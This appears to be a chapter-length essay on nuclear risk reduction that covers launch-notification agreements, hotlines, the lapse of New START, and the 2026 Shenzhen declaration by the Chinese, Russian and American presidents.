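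*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the crises of 1983 gave the effort new momentum in Washington. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner pressed for permanent offices that could exchange messages about nuclear dangers, and the two governments agreed in 1987 to set them up. The American office opened on 22 March 1988, and the first Soviet notification arrived on 2 June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The centres handle routine traffic, which helps in an emergency because staff who use a channel regularly will notice when it breaks.

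In May 1988 the two governments signed the agreement on launch notices that still applies. The U.S. Department of State's published version, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, covers any launch of an ICBM or SLBM. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The notice stays valid for four days, and the launching country need not report a cancellation, or a postponement within those four days.

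A notice reveals little that could help an enemy. For a submarine launch, it only has to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and the sender decides how large to make the impact area. Officers can still check the notice against their own data. If a missile rises from the stated area within the four days the notice covers, and its radar track leads to the stated impact area, they already have a harmless explanation and don't have to work one out under pressure.

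### When a notice goes missing

Launch notices also make an unannounced launch more suspicious. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million of the launches that officers detect is an attack. Governments then begin to announce 99 per cent of their harmless launches, and an attacker announces nothing. Officers can relax about nearly every launch, but the chance that an unannounced one is an attack rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000.

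A launch notice helps only if the receiving government's bureaucracy passes it on to the people watching the radar screens, and a lost notice can do harm. In 1995 Norway announced the launch of its research rocket, but the message probably never reached the Russian radar crew. The 1988 agreement did not cover the launch, because Norway is not a party to it and the rocket was neither an ICBM nor an SLBM.

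In November 2024, Russia used the system to notify the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, Alberque and colleagues report. The 1988 agreement did not clearly require this notice because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. The notice gave American officers an explanation for the launch before they saw it, even though the United States was arming Ukraine.

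Nobody has shown that they would have misread the launch otherwise. Russia may also have meant its warning about a new missile partly as a threat. Alberque and colleagues suggest studying how Moscow has used such agreements during the war to manipulate other governments' sense of risk. Still, the United States could copy the practice. If it ever fired ICBMs at North Korea across Russia, telling Moscow the target before launch would let Russian officers check it against their radar tracks.

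It is hard to say how many false alarms launch notices have prevented. A successful notice leaves no alarm for historians to find.

### The warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their countries would share information from their missile warning systems. A June 2000 memorandum detailed plans for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have staffed it around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support.

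The two sides planned to report their own ICBM and SLBM launches first, as their sensors detected them. They would then have added other ballistic missiles that flew more than 1,500 km or climbed above 500 km, including some fired by third countries, and later missiles with a range of only 500 km. Each report would have given the time, place and direction of the launch, the general class of missile, and when and where it would land. Officers need these facts to correct a misattribution or a misread target. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 climbed to three times the 500 km threshold, so a centre that also counted research rockets could have covered it.

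A second memorandum, signed in December 2000, would have required notices before and after launches of space rockets and many shorter-range missiles. Neither plan took effect. The Bush administration gave priority to missile defence, and the two governments could not agree on who would pay, who would be liable for accidents and how Russia would tax the project. Russia then refused to begin the wider notices while the United States was building missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks resumed under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

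Podvig worried that each side might distrust the other's live data in a crisis. That concern applies to the part of the plan that covered American and Russian missiles, but much less to launches by other countries, which neither host would have had much reason to hide. For example, when Russia's count of North Korean missiles differed from everyone else's in July 2006, officers in a shared centre could have compared tracks.

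NATO and Russia did get a shared system working for aircraft. From 2011, coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow exchanged radar data so that both sides could spot a hijacked airliner crossing between them. NATO and Russia abandoned the system in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, even though hijackers threatened both sides equally.

### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, but much of what it provided had stopped before then. The table draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

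| What New START provided | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections of nuclear bases | 2020, by agreement during the pandemic; Russia later refused to restart them |
| Meetings of the commission that dealt with disputes | 2020, in the same way |
| Exchanges of data on forces, notifications about them, and telemetry (measurements that a missile transmits during a test) | 2023, when Russia stopped and the United States followed |
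| Limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total | 5 February 2026 |
| The duty not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other means of monitoring the treaty | 5 February 2026 |

The value of these provisions lay in what officers knew before an alarm, since none could have settled one in progress. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) points out that New START was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. All 400 deployed American ICBMs carry one warhead each, but about half could carry three, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the United States loaded them fully, a Russian officer who detected ten ICBMs would have to expect 20 warheads on average instead of ten. The same false alarm would then look like a larger attack, though false alarms would be no more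 frequent.

Full loading would take years and is unlikely. The more immediate danger is that planners who can no longer check will assume the worst. Even before the treaty expired, American officials judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but without inspections they could not be sure.

Launch notices did not end with New START, because they rest on a separate 1988 agreement that has no end date. A party must give 12 months' written notice to withdraw, so even a withdrawal announced on the day New START expired could not have taken effect before February 2027. People often connect the notices with New START. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko credited them to the treaty. He explained that they let warning crews track a test launch knowing it is a test,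 and he urged both governments to keep sending them.

The hotline, the 1971 and 1972 agreements and the risk reduction centres also remain. So does a 1989 agreement under which each side gives 14 days' notice of one major heavy bomber exercise each year.

It is less certain that both governments still send every launch notice. Russia said in October 2023 that it had continued to send them after suspending New START. Neither side has accused the other of stopping, and Alberque and colleagues infer from this that the exchange survived the treaty's expiry. The inference is sensible, but most information about compliance is confidential, and a government might complain in private.

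The numerical limits now depend on restraint. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined and called for a new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did. An American official, asked about reports of an informal deal, said he knew of none.

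In February 2026, as the treaty lapsed, the American military command in Europe restored contact between senior American and Russian commanders. That contact had stopped in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### China, Russia and the United States

Most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russia, so Moscow spent years asking for launch notices and got an agreement in 2009. It covers missiles with a range above 2,000 km that one country fires in the other's general direction. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice and confirm the launch within 48 hours. The two governments have extended the agreement to December 2030.

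Since its sixth year, the agreement has let each side leave two launches a year unannounced. This protects some secrets, but it makes a missing notice weaker evidence of an attack than it would be between Washington and Moscow. The agreement's limit on launch direction is also becoming outdated, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that can reach Russia by travelling the other way round the world.

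China has no such agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues think Chinese officials fear that notices would tell American intelligence when to watch. Officials also seem to worry that safer encounters would make the United States bolder near China's coast, which resembles Snyder's stability-instability paradox. That worry is reasonable when it concerns ships and aircraft meeting at sea, but it is a poor objection to announcing a missile test, because a notice does not make it safer for an American ship to sail close to China.

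In September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It reportedly told the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand beforehand, but it made no promise to do so again.

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. Callers on the military line are supposed to give 48 hours' notice, except in an emergency. Many attempts to use the lines have failed, partly because the Chinese Communist Party wants to control any direct communication with the United States. China first placed a call on the military line in 2019. In August 2022 it cut off defence contacts with Washington over Taiwan, and they recovered only after the two presidents met in November 2023. The US Defense Department concludes that China grants or withholds military contacts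 according to American behaviour. If so, the military line is most likely to be unavailable in the kind of crisis it was set up for.

### India, Pakistan and the Hague Code

The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline since 1971. Their prime ministers have had temporary ones, which they often ignored or suspended during crises. Under a 2005 agreement, each country announces tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles at least 72 hours before a five-day launch window. It may not test from a site within 40 km of the border or let a missile land within 75 km of it. These limits help officers on the other side, because a missile that comes closer cannot be a permitted test.

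The agreement does not cover missiles fired from submerged submarines. It also excludes cruise missiles, so it would not have covered the BrahMos even if India had meant to fire it. It allows several launches in one window, and an attacker could use an announced test as cover. Each country accuses the other of failing to announce some tests, so officers cannot conclude much from a missing notice.

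The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 was an attempt to extend launch notices to the whole world. About 150 countries have signed the code, which commits them to announce their ballistic missile and space launches, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not signed. Russia stopped sending notices under the code in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010. The notices are confidential and nobody enforces the code, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works now.

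The next table sorts the 36 pairs of nuclear states. "None listed" means that Alberque and colleagues do not list a hotline for that pair, though one may exist. Some pairs, such as London and Washington, hardly need a special line to reach each other.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Hotline | Two-party launch notices | Both in the Hague Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Russia | 1 | 1963 | 1988 | Yes |
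| Russia–China | 1 | 1998 | 2009 | No |
| India–Pakistan | 1 | 1971 | 2005 | No |
| United States–China | 1 | 1998 | None | No |
| Russia–France, Russia–United Kingdom | 2 | 1966, 1967 | None | Yes |
| Russia–India, United States–India | 2 | 1995, 2015 | None | Yes |
| China–India | 1 | 2010, not working | None | No |
| United States, United Kingdom and France with each other | 3 | None listed | None | Yes |
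| India with the United Kingdom and France | 2 | None listed | None | Yes |
| China with the United Kingdom and France | 2 | None listed | None | No |
| Pakistan with the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France | 5 | None listed | None | No |
| Israel with all eight others | 8 | None listed | None | No |
| North Korea with the other seven | 7 | None listed | None | No |

Of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states, three have both a hotline and a two-party agreement on launch notices, six have only a hotline, and 27 have neither on the list. If the Hague Code is counted, 12 pairs have some arrangement for launch notices and 24 have none. Fifteen of those 24 include Israel, North Korea or both.

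Every additional nuclear state makes this patchwork harder to complete. A tenth state would need nine new two-party agreements with the others, but only one link to a shared centre. In 1999 Russia proposed a similar international centre, which would detect launches and pass the information to every member. The plan also included security guarantees and joint missile defences, and other governments did not take it up. A simpler centre might have been more likely to win support, although every member would still have had to trust the people running it.

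Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow, two-party agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones fail. There are too few cases to establish a general rule, but the record from Moscow to Islamabad fits this conclusion. The agreements most likely to survive therefore do little about misattribution, which involves a third state.

### Whether anyone would call, and be believed

A hotline helps during a false alarm only if someone decides to use it. India did not use its army hotline after the BrahMos launch, even though a call would only have embarrassed it. A government that suspects an attack risks more by calling, because the call would alert the suspected attacker that it was considering a response.

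The person who answers the hotline may also lie. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack is under way. An innocent government would deny having fired, but a guilty one would probably deny it too, say nine times in ten. A denial would then lower the probability of an attack only to about 47 per cent.

A statement that the president's own officers can check is much more useful. For example, the other government might say that a missile left a certain base by accident and will land at a certain place in the ocean. If a missile aimed at the president's country would fit that statement only one time in 50, a radar track that fits it lowers the probability of an attack from 50 to about 2 per cent. The best use of a hotline in an alarm is therefore to pass on facts that officers can verify, such as a launch point and an expected impact area, although leaders who know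 each other well may also learn something from tone of voice.

On the figures for an ICBM attack, the president would have about eight minutes after radar confirmation to order a launch from the silos. If a hotline message takes three minutes to write, send and translate, and the reply takes three more, the other government has two minutes to find out what its own forces have done. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave no time for this exchange. A hotline is therefore most useful to governments that can wait, because a government that fires only after an explosion could exchange many messages first.

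The government at the other end of a hotline also cannot speak for other countries. If Russian officers believed that a missile from the Atlantic was American when another country had fired it, Washington could truthfully deny responsibility but could not prove who was responsible, and Moscow might have no hotline to the country that was. Sharing American satellite data would help more than a denial, but Russia would be receiving the evidence from its main suspect. The unopened centre in Moscow would have eased this problem, because Russian and American officers would already have spent years comparing data about other countries' launches and would know how far to trust it.

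Launch notices avoid some of these difficulties because the sender makes a checkable statement before the launch can cause alarm. They don't help with an accidental launch, which nobody can announce in advance, or with computer errors like those that caused the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks.

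The declaration gave no timetable either. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a significant outcome would be a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start talks among diplomatic, political and military experts. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, saw no basis yet for official disarmament talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to *Рябков* (2026),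 a report in the Moscow business daily Vedomosti. His remark does not contradict the declaration, because talks about risks can start before talks about disarmament, but it suggests that Moscow expects little progress soon.

China may have softened its position on arms control slightly. It has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins them, but the Arms Control Association notes that Xi's published statement left this condition out. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, although their officials met quietly in 2026 about American claims that China had tested a nuclear weapon.

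If the dialogue begins, launch notices would be an obvious early subject. The United States and Russia already exchange them, as do Russia and China, so the United States and China are the only pair without such an arrangement. Alberque and colleagues expect Russia to reject a single three-way agreement, because it insists that Britain and France take part in any wider nuclear talks. An agreement between only the United States and China would avoid that dispute. It would also not limit the size of China's arsenal, and its text could be modeled on the notice China sent in 2024.
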